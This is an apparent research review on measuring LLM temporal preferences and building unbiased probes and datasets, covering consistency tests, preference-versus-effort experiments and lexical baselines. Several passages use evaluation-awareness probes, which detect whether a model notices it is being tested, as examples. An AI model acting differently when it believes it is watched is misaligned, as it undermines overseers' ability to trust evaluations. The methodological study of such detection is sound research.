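The easiest property to test is monotonicity. A model that chooses $75 in 61 days over a smaller, sooner reward should also choose $85 in 61 days, or $75 in 30 days, over that same reward. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tested this with later rewards of about $25, $55 and $85 against a range of smaller, sooner ones. The researchers fitted the probability of waiting as a function of the delay and the percentage gained by waiting. For most models, including several that reason before answering, the probability did not rise steadily with the gain and fall steadily with the delay as it should.

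A failure here also undermines the other measurements. A binary search assumes that the answer changes only once as the sum rises. If it changes back and forth, the search will stop at one of several flip points, which may partly explain why the two estimates for Qwen3-4B differ so much. Fitting a hyperbola will also produce a k even if the choices have no order.

*Incoherent Values?* (2026) holds one option fixed and steps the other through tiers, with and without reasoning, a design that would suit this check. A researcher could offer $55 today against $75 after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 days, and count how often the model goes back to choosing the $75 after choosing the $55 at a shorter delay. A model that always takes the larger sum would pass with no reversals, so its choice also has to change at some delay.

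Transitivity rules out circular preferences. The hyperbolic formula gives each option one value, so a model that follows it cannot prefer $55 today to $75 in 61 days, the $75 to $95 in 122 days, and the $95 to $55 today. If a model does make these three choices, no value of k fits all of them, and neither does any other single scale of value.

How consistently models choose seems to depend on the options. *Utility Engineering* used 500 outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid hitting the Earth, and the largest models' preferences formed a cycle in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triads. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) reports much less consistency. Of 60 sets of moral choices by five models, 36 fitted a single ranking and only 8 met a stricter standard. GPT-5.2 did best, with 10 of its 12 sets fitting a single ranking. This test is harder because a whole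 set must fit, but the options also seem to matter, since few models are likely to choose inconsistently between a kayak and an asteroid impact. Choices between sums and delays near the point of indifference are probably more like the moral choices.

*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles occur because a model has several orderings, and that researchers should not treat cycles simply as a fault to correct. A model might be patient in questions that sound like investment and impatient in questions that sound like paying bills, and be consistent within each group. An average k would describe neither group. Transitive choices wouldn't establish a temporal preference either, since a model that ranks options by urgency is also transitive.

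Paraphrasing changes the wording but keeps the amounts and dates. *Empirical Characterization of Temporal Constraint Processing in LLMs* (Marín, 2025) found that rewording can remove much of a model's apparent skill at reasoning about time. The test had eight scenarios, each with a right answer, such as a chemical spill that requires a response within 20 minutes when the alert went out 25 minutes ago. Three models scored 100% with conversational prompts. With structured prompts that required a yes or no answer, Phi-3-mini's score fell by 25 percentage points, Qwen2.5-7B's by 37.5 and a distilled DeepSeek-R1's by 62.5.

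Marín attributes the losses to pattern matching, but the data are too limited to support this. With eight scenarios, the losses amount to two, three and five answers. The second experiment also used a stricter rule for extracting answers, so some of the lost points may come from replies in the wrong format. And the models that answered yes to everything have a reported accuracy of 0%, even though yes was correct in half of the scenarios. The study gives good reason to run a paraphrase test, but it is a poor estimate of how much wording matters. A better test of temporal preference would use the same scoring throughout, find the point of indifference under several wordings, and check whether the differences between wordings are small compared with the effect under study.

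The last test compares forced answers with free ones. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), 24 models could answer "equal preference" or "depends" instead of choosing. When asked to state their preferences, they gave one of these answers in 48% to 100% of cases, depending on the model. A forced choice would have turned all of these into apparent preferences. An "equal preference" answer near a fitted indifference point supports the fit, whereas "depends" may mean that the question left out information needed to choose, such as whether the person has urgent bills.

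Format can also change the measured strength of a preference without reversing it. When GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between tasks, the ratings fitted to their choices had the same signs in free text as in a structured format that forced a choice, but sometimes differed substantially in size. This was partly because, in free text, both models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked. In a test of temporal preference, a model could likewise appear patient in two formats but have a different fitted k in each.

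### Do consistent choices guide behaviour?

Even a model that passes all these tests might have a preference that appears only when someone asks it to choose. *Utility Engineering* argues that consistent choices reveal values that the model acts on. It asked 23 models to choose between each pair of outcomes 20 times, ten in each order. It then used each model's choices to fit a utility for each outcome, a number for how much the model values it. For GPT-4o, the utilities predicted 92% of the choices left out of the fit, compared with about 50% for a model answering at random.

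They then asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. This is evidence that the utilities apply outside the A-or-B format, but naming a painting is still a stated choice with no consequences for the model.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked whether a model works harder for an outcome it prefers. They first fitted utilities for seven models over four kinds of outcome: political policies, and lives saved grouped by religion, by animal species and by country. The models' choices were orderly, and the utilities predicted 94% of held-out choices.

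Each model then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations for a supposed competition. According to the prompt, a sponsor would fund a given outcome, such as saving 60 giant pandas, if the entry won. Two versions of a prompt differed only in whether the outcome came from the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. Three language models judged the 8,400 pairs of entries in both orders, without seeing the promised outcomes.

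If preferences drove effort, the entries written for preferred outcomes should have won more often. They won 51.2% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%, and no model did reliably better on any task. Other changes to the prompt did affect quality:

| Comparison | Share of wins for the first version |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Urging the model to do its best against no urging | 76.8% |
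| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, and the judges could detect the improvement. The preferred outcomes brought no improvement over the prompt without urging, so the models still had room to write better. Larger gaps in utility did not help, and neither did letting the models reason on the essay task. Zhou and Ackerman conclude that coherent paired choices should not count as evidence that a preference motivates behaviour.

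In the comments on *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post about the same experiments, one reader objected that the models could probably tell the competition was fake. The reply was that harmful outcomes in the same kind of prompt did lower quality, and that the models' written reasoning rarely showed suspicion. This answer is reasonable but incomplete, because developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so a harmful sponsor may trigger a partial refusal even in a story the model doesn't believe. The example prompt in the post also tells the model to "focus solely on the essay topic", which is close to an instruction to ignore the sponsor.

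Another reader pointed to a paper which found that models' reports of their motivation agreed with their choices. The reply was that liking a task differs from liking an outcome. A model that reports liking a task may just be predicting that it will do the task well, whereas the competition kept the task fixed and changed only what followed from success.

The two sets of results are compatible if "acting on" a preference means something different in each. *Utility Engineering* shows that fitted utilities partly predict what a model says it would choose, while Zhou and Ackerman show that such utilities do not predict how well it writes. An assistant trained to do good work for any user might have real preferences that never affect its effort. Advice may be a better place to look for these preferences, since Zhou and Ackerman cite work by Slama and colleagues (2026) in which models' donation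 advice and refusals followed their measured preferences, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent.

None of the competition prompts varied when an outcome would occur, so they don't test temporal preference. A direct test would measure a model's discount rate with two-option questions, then ask it for open-ended advice on what to do with a bonus or how to divide a research budget. If the choices express a preference that models act on, models with lower discount rates should recommend more saving and longer projects, even when the request mentions neither.

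## Writing prompts that separate meaning from wording

To train a probe for time horizon, or to compute a steering vector, a researcher needs many texts labelled short-term or long-term. Researchers usually write them as minimal pairs, two texts that differ in only one respect. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face*, a web page that describes several such datasets, gives the example of a verbose and a concise answer that mean the same thing. Two texts with different time horizons must differ in meaning, and therefore in some of their words, so a probe can learn the words instead of the meaning.

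Closely matched prompts can still confound meaning with wording. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes 16 pairs of prompts for finding a direction that shows whether a model detects that it is being tested. The prompts in each pair shared a task and matched in style, length and topic, and differed only in wording that suggested a test or ordinary use. The paper argues that this makes it unlikely that the probe captures unrelated features. But because this wording differs in every pair, the pairs cannot distinguish the idea of a test from words such as "benchmark".

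Rios-Sialer and colleagues, who studied Qwen3-4B, and Mráz and Shenk, who studied Qwen3-32B, used these main sets of prompts:

| Dataset | Size | Where time appears |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit pairs (both models) | 500 pairs for each model | In time words, such as "this quarter" or "10 years" |
| Implicit pairs (both models) | 500 pairs for Qwen3-4B, 300 for Qwen3-32B | Only in what the options describe |
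| Goal pairs (Qwen3-4B) | 160 pairs | In a goal that takes either hours or years |
| Investment prompts (Qwen3-4B) | 4,588 prompts | In the payment dates and, in most prompts, a stated horizon of one second to five centuries |
| Money questions (Qwen3-32B) | 768 questions | In a delay of one hour to 3,650 days |

The studies share an author, Justin Shenk, and their explicit and implicit pairs follow much the same design, so a flaw in that design would affect both studies.

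### Removing the time words

Explicit pairs state the time outright. Mráz and Shenk ask what to consider when developing a roadmap, and contrast "What we can deliver in the next 30 days" with "What position we want in 10 years". A probe trained on such pairs may have learned only to associate "years" with one label and "days" with the other. Rios-Sialer and colleagues spread their explicit pairs over 25 topics, from hiring to crisis response. A probe is then less likely to learn something peculiar to one topic, but the same kinds of time words appear in every topic.

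The implicit pairs leave out time words. Rios-Sialer and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 50 pairs for each of ten contrasts, including fixing against building, consuming against investing, and reacting against anticipating. In one pair, the choice is whether an organisation should focus on "Firefighting and troubleshooting" or "Culture-building and capability development". This design removes only one kind of lexical cue, although they say it "isolates temporal reasoning from lexical cues". If "build", "invest" and "redesign" recur in the long-term options, and "fix" and "contain" recur in the short-term ones, a probe can learn those words as easily as it could learn "years".

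Varying the vocabulary would not be enough because, as Mráz and Shenk acknowledge, "long-horizon answers often become more systemic, preventive, and abstract". Their question about a failing system also doesn't specify the times involved. A team might redesign a small system in an afternoon, while containing the damage from an oil spill can take years.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues screened their explicit and implicit pairs. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had written the pairs, and Gemini 3 Flash scored each one from 1 to 5 on four criteria: vocabulary, including the absence of time words from implicit pairs; length and grammar; similarity in formality, specificity and sentiment; and a clear contrast between immediate and long-term. The researchers revised or discarded pairs that averaged below 3.5.

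An average score can hide a serious flaw. If the average covers all four criteria, a pair with three scores of 4 and one of 2 gets exactly 3.5, which is enough to pass. Scoring pairs one at a time also cannot reveal that "redesign" appears in long-term options throughout the dataset. Rios-Sialer and colleagues acknowledge that their contrastive labels "were synthetically assigned and lack human validation", so it is unknown whether people would sort these options the same way.

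In *Structured but Silent*, Choo, Song and colleagues (2026) used a stricter check on a set of requests to AI assistants. A second model predicted the labels without seeing the intended ones, and judged whether each request was natural and unambiguous. Blind labelling would suit temporal pairs too, but a language model may rely on the same associations between words and time that the check is supposed to catch, so people should label at least a sample.

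### Matching pairs token by token

In the goal pairs, each prompt contains one goal and a question about whether it is short-term or long-term. One pair contrasts "cook a warm dinner for the family" with "become a top chef in the city". Each of the 320 prompts is 34 tokens long, including seven for the goal. Rios-Sialer and colleagues banned time words from the goals. The question mentions "short-term" first in half of the pairs and "long-term" first in the other half.

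Equal length is mainly useful for activation patching. The activation at the twelfth token of one prompt can replace the one at the twelfth token of the other, and both tokens will have the same role in the sentence. The investment prompts vary in length because "8 months" and "$500,000" take different numbers of tokens, so the researchers had to estimate which positions correspond by matching the section headings and interpolating between them. Equal length also prevents a probe from using prompt length as a cue.

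Token alignment does not control for what the tokens mean. Becoming a top chef is more ambitious than cooking dinner, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues admit that the dataset "entangles temporal horizon with achievement vocabulary". A probe that detects ambition could therefore do well on it. To separate time horizon from ambition, the dataset would need modest goals that take years, such as paying off a mortgage, and prestigious goals that take an evening, such as cooking for a president.

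Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the pairs in batches of 20, and the researchers verified each batch by hand. They then kept only the 160 of 200 pairs that Qwen3-4B classified correctly. They judged 25 of the 40 failures to be ambiguous. The other 15 were mostly long scholarly projects or large-scale production, such as "catalog moon lore from old hill folk". Goals like this take years but sound less like worldly success, so dropping them may have linked a goal's duration more closely to achievement in the remaining pairs. Some such filter is hard to avoid, because patching needs pairs in which the model answers the two prompts differently.

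### Changing one number in a fixed text

A researcher can also change only the time horizon in a prompt. The investment prompts all use the same headed sections, one of which may state a horizon. Changing "1 year" to "5 years" in that section alters only a number and a plural ending, so any difference in the activations must come from that change.

The number could then explain a probe's success. In the example configuration that Rios-Sialer and colleagues print, the horizon takes 16 values or is absent. The number 1 appears with every unit from seconds to centuries, but 3 and 5 appear only with years, decades or centuries. A probe that detected a 3 or a 5 could therefore pick out horizons of three years or more without representing duration. Adding "5 seconds" and "3 days" would break the link between these numbers and long horizons.

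Rios-Sialer and colleagues also let the delays of the two options overlap. In the printed configuration, short-term payments arrive after one day to 20 years and long-term payments after one to 100 years, so a "short-term" payment sometimes arrives later than the "long-term" one it is paired with. If each range contains five values evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, this happens in 4 of the 25 combinations. They report no systematic effect of the overlap, but anyone who reuses the labels should recompute them from the dates.

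Using fixed text also makes the result specific to that text. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical tasks in six framings that announced an evaluation and six that suggested ordinary use. Each of the 36 pairs of evaluation and ordinary framings gave a direction for whether a model detects that it is being tested. Directions from the same pair of framings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Directions from different framings had a similarity of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

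More tasks would have made each direction more precise but just as dependent on the phrasing. The investment prompts all share one layout and one subject, finance. If time behaves like Noël's concept, a few new layouts would help a researcher find a general direction for time more than thousands of new amounts and dates would.

### Crossing time with vocabulary

In a crossed design, every combination of meaning and wording occurs, so neither predicts the other. The four options below cross the time of an outcome with vocabulary style. The word-based reader has learned from ordinary pairs that "emergency" means short-term and "strategic" means long-term. The meaning-based reader classifies each option by when the flooding would happen.

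| Option | Word-based reader | Meaning-based reader |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency repairs against flooding now, not in 2080 | Short-term | Short-term |
| Emergency repairs against flooding in 2080, not now | Short-term | Long-term |
| A strategic redesign against flooding now, not in 2080 | Long-term | Short-term |
| A strategic redesign against flooding in 2080, not now | Long-term | Long-term |

Ordinary datasets consist mostly of options like those in the top and bottom rows, where the readers agree. If a question offers the two middle options and asks which is long-term, the word-based reader picks the strategic redesign and the meaning-based reader picks the emergency repairs. Counting time words doesn't help distinguish the options, because all four contain "now", "not" and "2080".

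The word-based reader's accuracy equals the share of options in which vocabulary and time agree. It scores 50% if all four combinations are equally common, but 90% if vocabulary and time agree in 90% of the options. Adding a few crossed options to a large ordinary dataset will therefore do little to stop a probe from learning vocabulary.

A small set of prompts can still be a good test. Choo and colleagues wrote 220 requests whose wording suggests the wrong label. In one, the user mentions a report titled "Current Stock" that lists 44 cables, and asks how many it lists. The title suggests that an assistant must look up live inventory, but the request already contains the answer. Probes on four models beat the best text-based classifier on this set by about 20 to 24 percentage points, so they were using more than the misleading words.

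Half of Choo and colleagues' training data also comes from a crossed set, which has a request for every combination of three yes-or-no properties within each scenario: whether the task needs outside information, whether it needs calculation or other processing, and whether it changes anything in the world. The scenario therefore predicts none of the labels. But they label the last property by the explicit verbs in the request, so "book" counts as a change and "find a hotel" does not. A probe that detects verbs is then right by definition, and no crossing can separate meaning from wording unless the labels themselves depend on meaning.

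Formats can be crossed in the same way, as *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) does with benchmark-style and casual prompts. Numbers are even easier to cross. Mráz and Shenk combine eight ratios of the later sum to the immediate one with twelve delays and eight overall scales. An offer to double the money appears both as $30 now or $60 later and as $800 now or $1,600 later, so no particular sum indicates a good offer.

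The flood options vary time horizon independently of urgent vocabulary, but not independently of urgency itself. Flooding in 2080 is not pressing, even if someone describes the repairs as an emergency. Urgency depends on when somebody has to act, while time horizon depends on when the outcome arrives, so a researcher has to vary the two separately. For example, "Order the steel tonight, before the mill closes, for the 2080 flood barrier" is urgent but has a distant outcome, while "Pick a film for tonight" has a near outcome but little urgency.

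Each additional property with two values doubles the number of combinations, so crossing time horizon with urgency, abstraction, option order and answer label gives 32. Some combinations will read oddly, and a model may process odd text differently, so it helps to have people rate how natural the options sound and to report results for each combination separately.

### Other units and other languages

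Researchers can also restate a delay in other units, such as "365 days" for "a year". When every delay is in days, as Mráz and Shenk's mostly were, a larger number always means a longer delay, so a probe could respond to the size of the number alone. Mixed units separate number size from delay length, because 700 minutes is shorter than 2 years. A dataset that states each delay in several units lets researchers check whether a probe treats equal delays alike and whether it responds to the length of the delay or the size of the number.

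Models can handle one way of stating a time better than another. In *Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, Ammar Khodja, Bechet and colleagues tested whether 18 models could match past facts to the periods when they were true. Orange, the telecoms company whose website describes the code, notes that a model may recognise a fact when the question says 2020 but fail when it says March 2020. So if a probe fails on restated delays, the probe may have learned the words rather than their meaning, or the model may not have understood the restatement. Asking the model whether two phrases name about the same delay helps distinguish these explanations.

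Translating a prompt replaces almost every word at once. Numerals stay the same ("20 years" becomes "20 ans" in French), so it is better to spell them out for this test. Translation doesn't separate correlated concepts, because an option that is urgent in English is still urgent in French. A probe that still works after translation may also have learned specific words rather than their meaning. The model may represent "redesign" and its French equivalent similarly, in which case a probe that had learned the English word would respond to the French one too.

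### Auditing the options

Before recording any activations, a researcher can measure how well the words alone predict the labels. The standard tool is a bag-of-words classifier, which sees how often each word occurs but not the order of the words. The audit has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the text of the options, without the questions. Then try adjacent word pairs, short sequences of characters, and length alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that character sequences predicted unsafe prompts best among these inputs. They can also catch the stem that "redesign" and "designing" share.
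2. Test it on pairs that it has not seen, keeping all versions of a pair together. In a crossed dataset, two versions may share most of their words but have opposite labels. A classifier trained on one would tend to get the other wrong, which could push the score below chance and hide a leak.
3. Repeat the training with shuffled labels, to see how much scores vary by luck.
4. List the words with the largest weights, rewrite the options that contain them, and run the audit again until the score falls within the range for shuffled labels.

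Noël audited a set of 400 prompts on which several studies of evaluation awareness rely. A bag-of-words classifier separated the test prompts from real users' requests with an AUROC of 0.993. AUROC is the probability that a random example of one class scores above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The AUROC was 0.515 with shuffled labels, with a spread of 0.046, and 0.595 when only length was used. According to its weights, the bag-of-words classifier identified the test prompts, which were multiple-choice questions, by the words "choice" and "choices", and the real users' requests by "write", "message" and "me".

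Text written by language models needs the same check. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a word-based classifier detected sycophantic answers to factual questions with an AUC (the same measure) of 0.97 when Gemma wrote them and 0.88 when Llama did. Length should also be checked. In the Qwen3-4B pair about firefighting, the long-term option has 43 characters and the short-term one has 32, although the screening criteria included similar length. One pair can't establish a pattern, but if this one is typical, length alone will predict the label.

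Pairs whose wording gives away the answer can be removed instead of rewritten. *Public LLM Datasets on Hugging Face* describes a procedure for this called Audit-Prune. It started from a classifier that used six surface features, such as negation, hedging and length. Without seeing the questions, the classifier separated true from false answers in TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness, with an AUC of 0.715. Removing the pairs that gave away the answer left 476 of 790. Rewriting is probably better for temporal options, since deletion could remove nearly all the explicit pairs.

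A score at chance may only mean that the classifier had too little data. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) reports that a text classifier for toxicity scored 0.836 with 500 labelled examples and 0.904 with about 5,000. Bag-of-words classifiers also miss meanings that depend on word combinations, such as "not bad". In the flood options, no single word identifies the long-term option, but the word pair "not now" always does.

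Rewriting cannot remove every cue of this kind, because the text as a whole determines the meaning. A classifier that captured the meaning of the options would recover the labels from any valid dataset. The aim is therefore only to reduce classifiers that use single words or other simple features to chance accuracy. Repeated rewriting may lower the accuracy of only the classifier that guided it, so it helps to reserve one type of input, such as character sequences, for a classifier trained as a final check.

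A word audit can also miss differences in urgency or abstraction when the options express them in different words each time. To check for these differences, people can rate each option for urgency, abstraction and time horizon without seeing its label. If the urgency ratings alone predict the labels, the dataset needs more options whose urgency doesn't match their time horizon, even if the word classifier performs at chance. The time-horizon ratings would also provide the human validation that the contrastive labels for Qwen3-4B lack.

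## Training a probe and setting the baselines it must beat

An audit of the options shows how well their words alone predict the labels. A probe's accuracy means little until a researcher compares it with that figure and a few similar baselines. Both Qwen3 studies report probes that correctly classify at least 96% of held-out examples from the dataset they were trained on. This is impressive only if a classifier without access to the model's processing would score much lower.

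### Which activation to read

In both studies, the model reads one option at a time. Rios-Sialer and colleagues put a question and a single option in the user's message, such as "Organizational focus should be on" followed by "Culture-building and capability development". Mráz and Shenk give the question as context, then add one of the answers as though the model had written it. The model never chooses between the options, so a successful probe shows that its activations differ between long-term and short-term text, but not which it would choose. To predict a choice, a researcher would have to show the model both options and read an activation just before it answers.

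Rios-Sialer and colleagues first read the last token of the whole prompt. In Qwen3's chat format, this is the same newline in every prompt, so it carries information about the option only if attention has brought it there. When they switched to the last token of the option, accuracy at the best layer rose from about 93% to 99.2%, and the length of the difference-of-means vector rose from 2.62 to 30.30.

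They describe the earlier vector as "essentially normalized noise", but a probe could not classify 93% of options correctly from noise. The vector's short length doesn't show that it is noise either, because a short vector can separate two groups well if activations at that position vary little.

The newline has an advantage for telling meaning from wording, because its token never changes and a probe there cannot succeed by recognising it. A probe at the end of the option could succeed just by recognising the final token, since "development" and "troubleshooting" have different vectors before the model processes them. A researcher can record both positions in the same run, so it makes sense to report both.

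Mráz and Shenk instead average the activations over all the answer's tokens, which they expected to suit steering during generation. Averaging lets every word affect the result directly. If the word "redesign" raises the probe's score by 6 at its own token, it raises the average over a six-token answer by 1, wherever it appears.

### Two ways to find the direction

Logistic regression turns the probe's score s = w·h + b into a probability,

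P(long-term) = 1/(1 + e^(−s))

and searches for the w and b that make the training labels most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Rios-Sialer and colleagues fitted one such probe at each layer. They first rescaled the 2,560 numbers in the activation to have the same spread, because the penalty would otherwise favour the numbers that vary most.

The other method is the difference of means:

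d = μ_long − μ_short

To classify a new activation h, the researcher checks which side of the midpoint between the means it falls on:

s = d·(h − (μ_long + μ_short)/2)

Difference of means and logistic regression can give very different results. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, which vary independently and follow a normal distribution within each group of answers. The first is 1 higher on average for long-term answers and has a standard deviation of 0.2 within each group. The second is 3 higher on average but has a standard deviation of 6, perhaps because it mostly reflects the topic. The difference of means is (1, 3), which gives more weight to the noisier number. Along this direction, the groups are 10 apart with a standard deviation of 18, so the classifier is right only about 61% of the time. Logistic regression would give nearly all the weight to the first number and be right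 about 99% of the time.

Whitening fixes this problem by adjusting the difference of means for how much the activation values vary and how they vary together. Mráz and Shenk found a milder version of the same pattern. The plain difference of means scored 96%, while logistic regression and both whitened probes scored 99%. They still used the plain difference for steering.

Logistic regression's strength also makes it good at finding shortcuts. It tends to give heavy weight to a recurring word that leaves a small but reliable trace in the activations. The difference of means includes everything that differs on average between the two sets of texts, including wording. Neither method has a way to favour cues that reflect meaning over cues that reflect vocabulary.

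### Splitting the data and choosing a layer

Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained on 80% of a 300-pair subset of the implicit pairs, or 480 examples. With 2,560 numbers per example, some linear boundary will almost always separate the training examples perfectly, whatever their labels, so only accuracy on held-out examples is informative.

They kept both options of a pair on the same side of the split, reasoning that a probe could otherwise exploit the shared question text. In this dataset, memorising the question would more likely mislead the probe than help it, because each question appears once with each label. The rule matters more when a dataset repeats an option in several orders or label styles, since a probe could then recognise a test option from training. Mráz and Shenk also split by question, using 400 questions for training and 100 for testing.

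| Model and dataset | Probe | Best layer | Held-out accuracy | Held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, implicit pairs | Logistic regression | 26 of 0–35 | 99.2% | 120 |
| Qwen3-32B, explicit pairs | Logistic regression | 28 | 99.0% | 200 |
| Qwen3-32B, explicit pairs | Difference of means | 24 | 96.0% | 200 |
| Qwen3-32B, explicit pairs | Whitened versions of both | 32 | 99.0% | 200 |

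In Qwen3-4B, accuracy was about 80% at layer 0, passed 95% around layer 17 and peaked at layer 26, where the probe got 119 of 120 examples right.

These figures are the best accuracies among several layers, measured on the same examples used to choose the best layer, which favours layers that score well by chance. A layer with a true accuracy of 97% has about a one-in-eight chance of getting at least 119 of 120 examples right, and Qwen3-4B has 19 layers from layer 17 onwards. Their scores are not independent, but one of them could easily reach 99% by chance.

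Researchers should split the data into three parts, train the probes on the first, choose the layer on the second and report accuracy on the third. Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *What are They Thinking?*, used a 70/10/20 split for probes of abstract concepts such as ambition and envy.

The inflation is probably no more than a few percentage points, so the finding that the labels are readable still holds. But it makes close comparisons between layers unreliable, because accuracies of 95% and 99.2% differ by only five examples here. The best layer for reading is therefore uncertain, and so is the exact gap between it and the best layers for steering.

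High accuracy at these layers is also not specific to time. Between layers 19 and 31, Rios-Sialer and colleagues could read the reliability of a chain of reasoning steps, an unrelated property, with about 95% accuracy.

### What shuffled labels rule out

To test whether their result was an artefact, Rios-Sialer and colleagues trained ten more probes at each layer on randomly permuted labels. These probes scored about 50% at every layer. The researchers conclude that the control "rules out artifacts" and that the signal reflects "genuine temporal structure".

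The control does rule out overfitting. A probe with 2,560 weights can fit random labels in training, but the 50% result shows that this doesn't help it on held-out examples. Something in the activations must predict the true labels.

A probe that passes the permutation test may still be detecting only vocabulary, because permuting the labels breaks every connection between text and label, including those that run through particular words. If "build" appears in 80% of the long-term options and none of the short-term ones, a probe that detects only this word scores 90% on the true labels. After the permutation, "build" is about equally common under both labels, and accuracy falls to 50%. A purely lexical probe therefore passes the test just as well as one that detects time horizon. Noël's bag-of-words classifier also passed, although it used no activations.

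The same thing can happen with a model's own vectors. Abdelwahab and colleagues had GPT-4o write pairs of short passages with matching sentence structure, where only one passage in each pair expressed a concept such as ambition. They then averaged Llama-3-8B's input embeddings over each passage. An input embedding is the vector a model looks up for a token before its first layer, so the average ignores word order and context. A probe trained on these averages detected ambition with 87% accuracy.

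Randomising the training labels nevertheless lowered accuracy to around 50% at every layer. The paper takes this to suggest "a meaningful, rather than superficial, mapping" between embeddings and labels. But a probe trained on averaged input embeddings relies on which words occur, and the control did not reveal this.

### Control tasks and selectivity

An older control is better at detecting probes that memorise. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, were concerned that a powerful probe might learn a task by itself instead of revealing what a model represents. One of their examples was part-of-speech tagging, in which the probe labels each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For the control task, they gave each distinct word one random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising each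 word's tag.

Shuffled labels are different because they give a probe nothing to learn that would help with new examples. In a control task, the random tags are the same in training and testing, so memorisation pays off. Hewitt and Liang defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

For time horizon, a researcher could toss a coin for each word that ends an option, and label every option by its last word. "Development" might always count as short-term and "troubleshooting" as long-term. Suppose that two probes then gave these results:

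| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 96% | 66% | 30 points |
| Small neural network | 98% | 93% | 5 points |

The neural network is slightly more accurate on the real task, but its result is weaker evidence about the model because the network can memorise almost any assignment of labels to words. This control works only if some words appear in both the training and test options. If every option ended in a different word, the control would amount to shuffling the labels.

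High selectivity doesn't exclude a lexical explanation, and can even result from one. If "build", "invest" and "redesign" predict most of the real labels, the linear probe needs to learn only three words for the real task but hundreds for the control task. It would then do well on the real task and badly on the control, which is what high selectivity means. Selectivity measures how easily a probe can memorise a vocabulary, so it can't establish how few words the probe needs to learn to label the temporal pairs.

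Shrinking the probe has the same limitation. Abdelwahab and colleagues reduced the activations to fewer dimensions before training. At the last layer of Llama-3-8B, accuracy for ambition was 92% with all 4,096 dimensions, 88% with 80, and 84% with 40. A probe with 40 weights can memorise little, but it can still detect a few telltale words if the activations encode them clearly.

### Baselines that test for words

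To find out whether words could explain a probe's accuracy, a researcher has to train classifiers that get the words but not the model's full processing:

| Baseline | What the classifier gets | What a clearly better probe rules out as the full explanation | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata alone | Topic, length, option order, template | The layout of the dataset | Any cue in the words |
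| Bag of words | Which words occur | The individual words that the classifier learned | Related words, word combinations |
| Averaged input embeddings | The model's vector for each token, before any layer | Individual words, including related ones | Word combinations |
| Randomly initialised model | Activations from the same architecture without training | Token identity and position, mixed by an untrained network | Word associations learned in training |

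The 80% accuracy at layer 0 in Qwen3-4B is the closest to a word baseline among the probe results. If "layer 0" means the input embeddings, the probe reached that accuracy using only the last token of each option. If it means the output of the first layer, one layer of attention could have added information from earlier words. The second reading would fit the results for Llama-3-8B, where a last-token probe for ambition was near 50% on the input embeddings and reached 81% after one layer.

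In the implicit pairs, which contain no time words, a single layer is unlikely to have computed that developing capabilities takes longer than troubleshooting. More likely, words such as "development" are common in one set of options and rare in the other.

A cue can be invisible in a plot of the activations' first two principal components, the directions in which they vary most, and still be easy for a classifier to find. When Rios-Sialer and colleagues plotted the layer 0 activations this way, the explicit pairs split into visible groups, which the paper attributes to surface vocabulary, but the implicit pairs did not. The probe still reached about 80% on the implicit pairs at that layer.

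The layer-26 probe also clearly used more information than the layer-0 probe. Layer 0 missed about 24 of the 120 held-out options and layer 26 missed one, so the deeper probe must have got at least 23 of those 24 right. The additional information might be about time, or it might come from the other words in the option, which attention can carry to the last token over the 26 layers. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher should compare layer 26 with the averaged input embeddings of the whole option, because a single token at layer 0 is too weak a baseline.

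At most layers of Llama-3-8B, averaging activations over the passage gave better results than using the last token's activation, and the gap narrowed with depth. We would expect this if the last token's activation gradually accumulates information already present in the words.

Abdelwahab and colleagues argue that their models do more than add up words. They wrote 32-sentence stories in which only two sentences expressed ambition. At layer 13, the last-token probe rose above its threshold in those two sentences and fell below it afterwards. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern. But a running average dilutes any two sentences with everything that came before them. A probe on the average input embedding of the latest sentence alone would be a fairer word baseline, and it might well rise and fall in the same places.

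A word baseline is even more necessary for the explicit pairs. A bag-of-words classifier could probably come close to the 96–99% that Mráz and Shenk report for Qwen3-32B when the options contain phrases like "30 days" and "10 years", so those scores don't help much in deciding whether the probe detects the concept of time or just words about time.

A randomly initialised model has the same architecture as the trained one but random weights. It still gives each token its own vector, and its attention still mixes these vectors, so a probe can detect input words from its activations. If a probe does almost as well on the random model as on the trained one, its accuracy is no evidence that the trained model learned anything about time. Beating this baseline is only weak evidence that it did, because training gives words like "build" and "construct" similar embeddings, which helps a lexical probe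 with words missing from its training data. A researcher can remove this advantage by giving the baseline the trained embeddings and randomising only the layers above them.

### Metadata and the baseline staircase

Metadata is information about an example other than the content of interest. In paired data, each question comes with one long-term and one short-term option, so the question and its topic cannot predict the label, but the length of the option still can. If the probe is meant to predict the model's choices, the metadata should also include the order of the options, as the investment questions with a two-year deadline illustrate.

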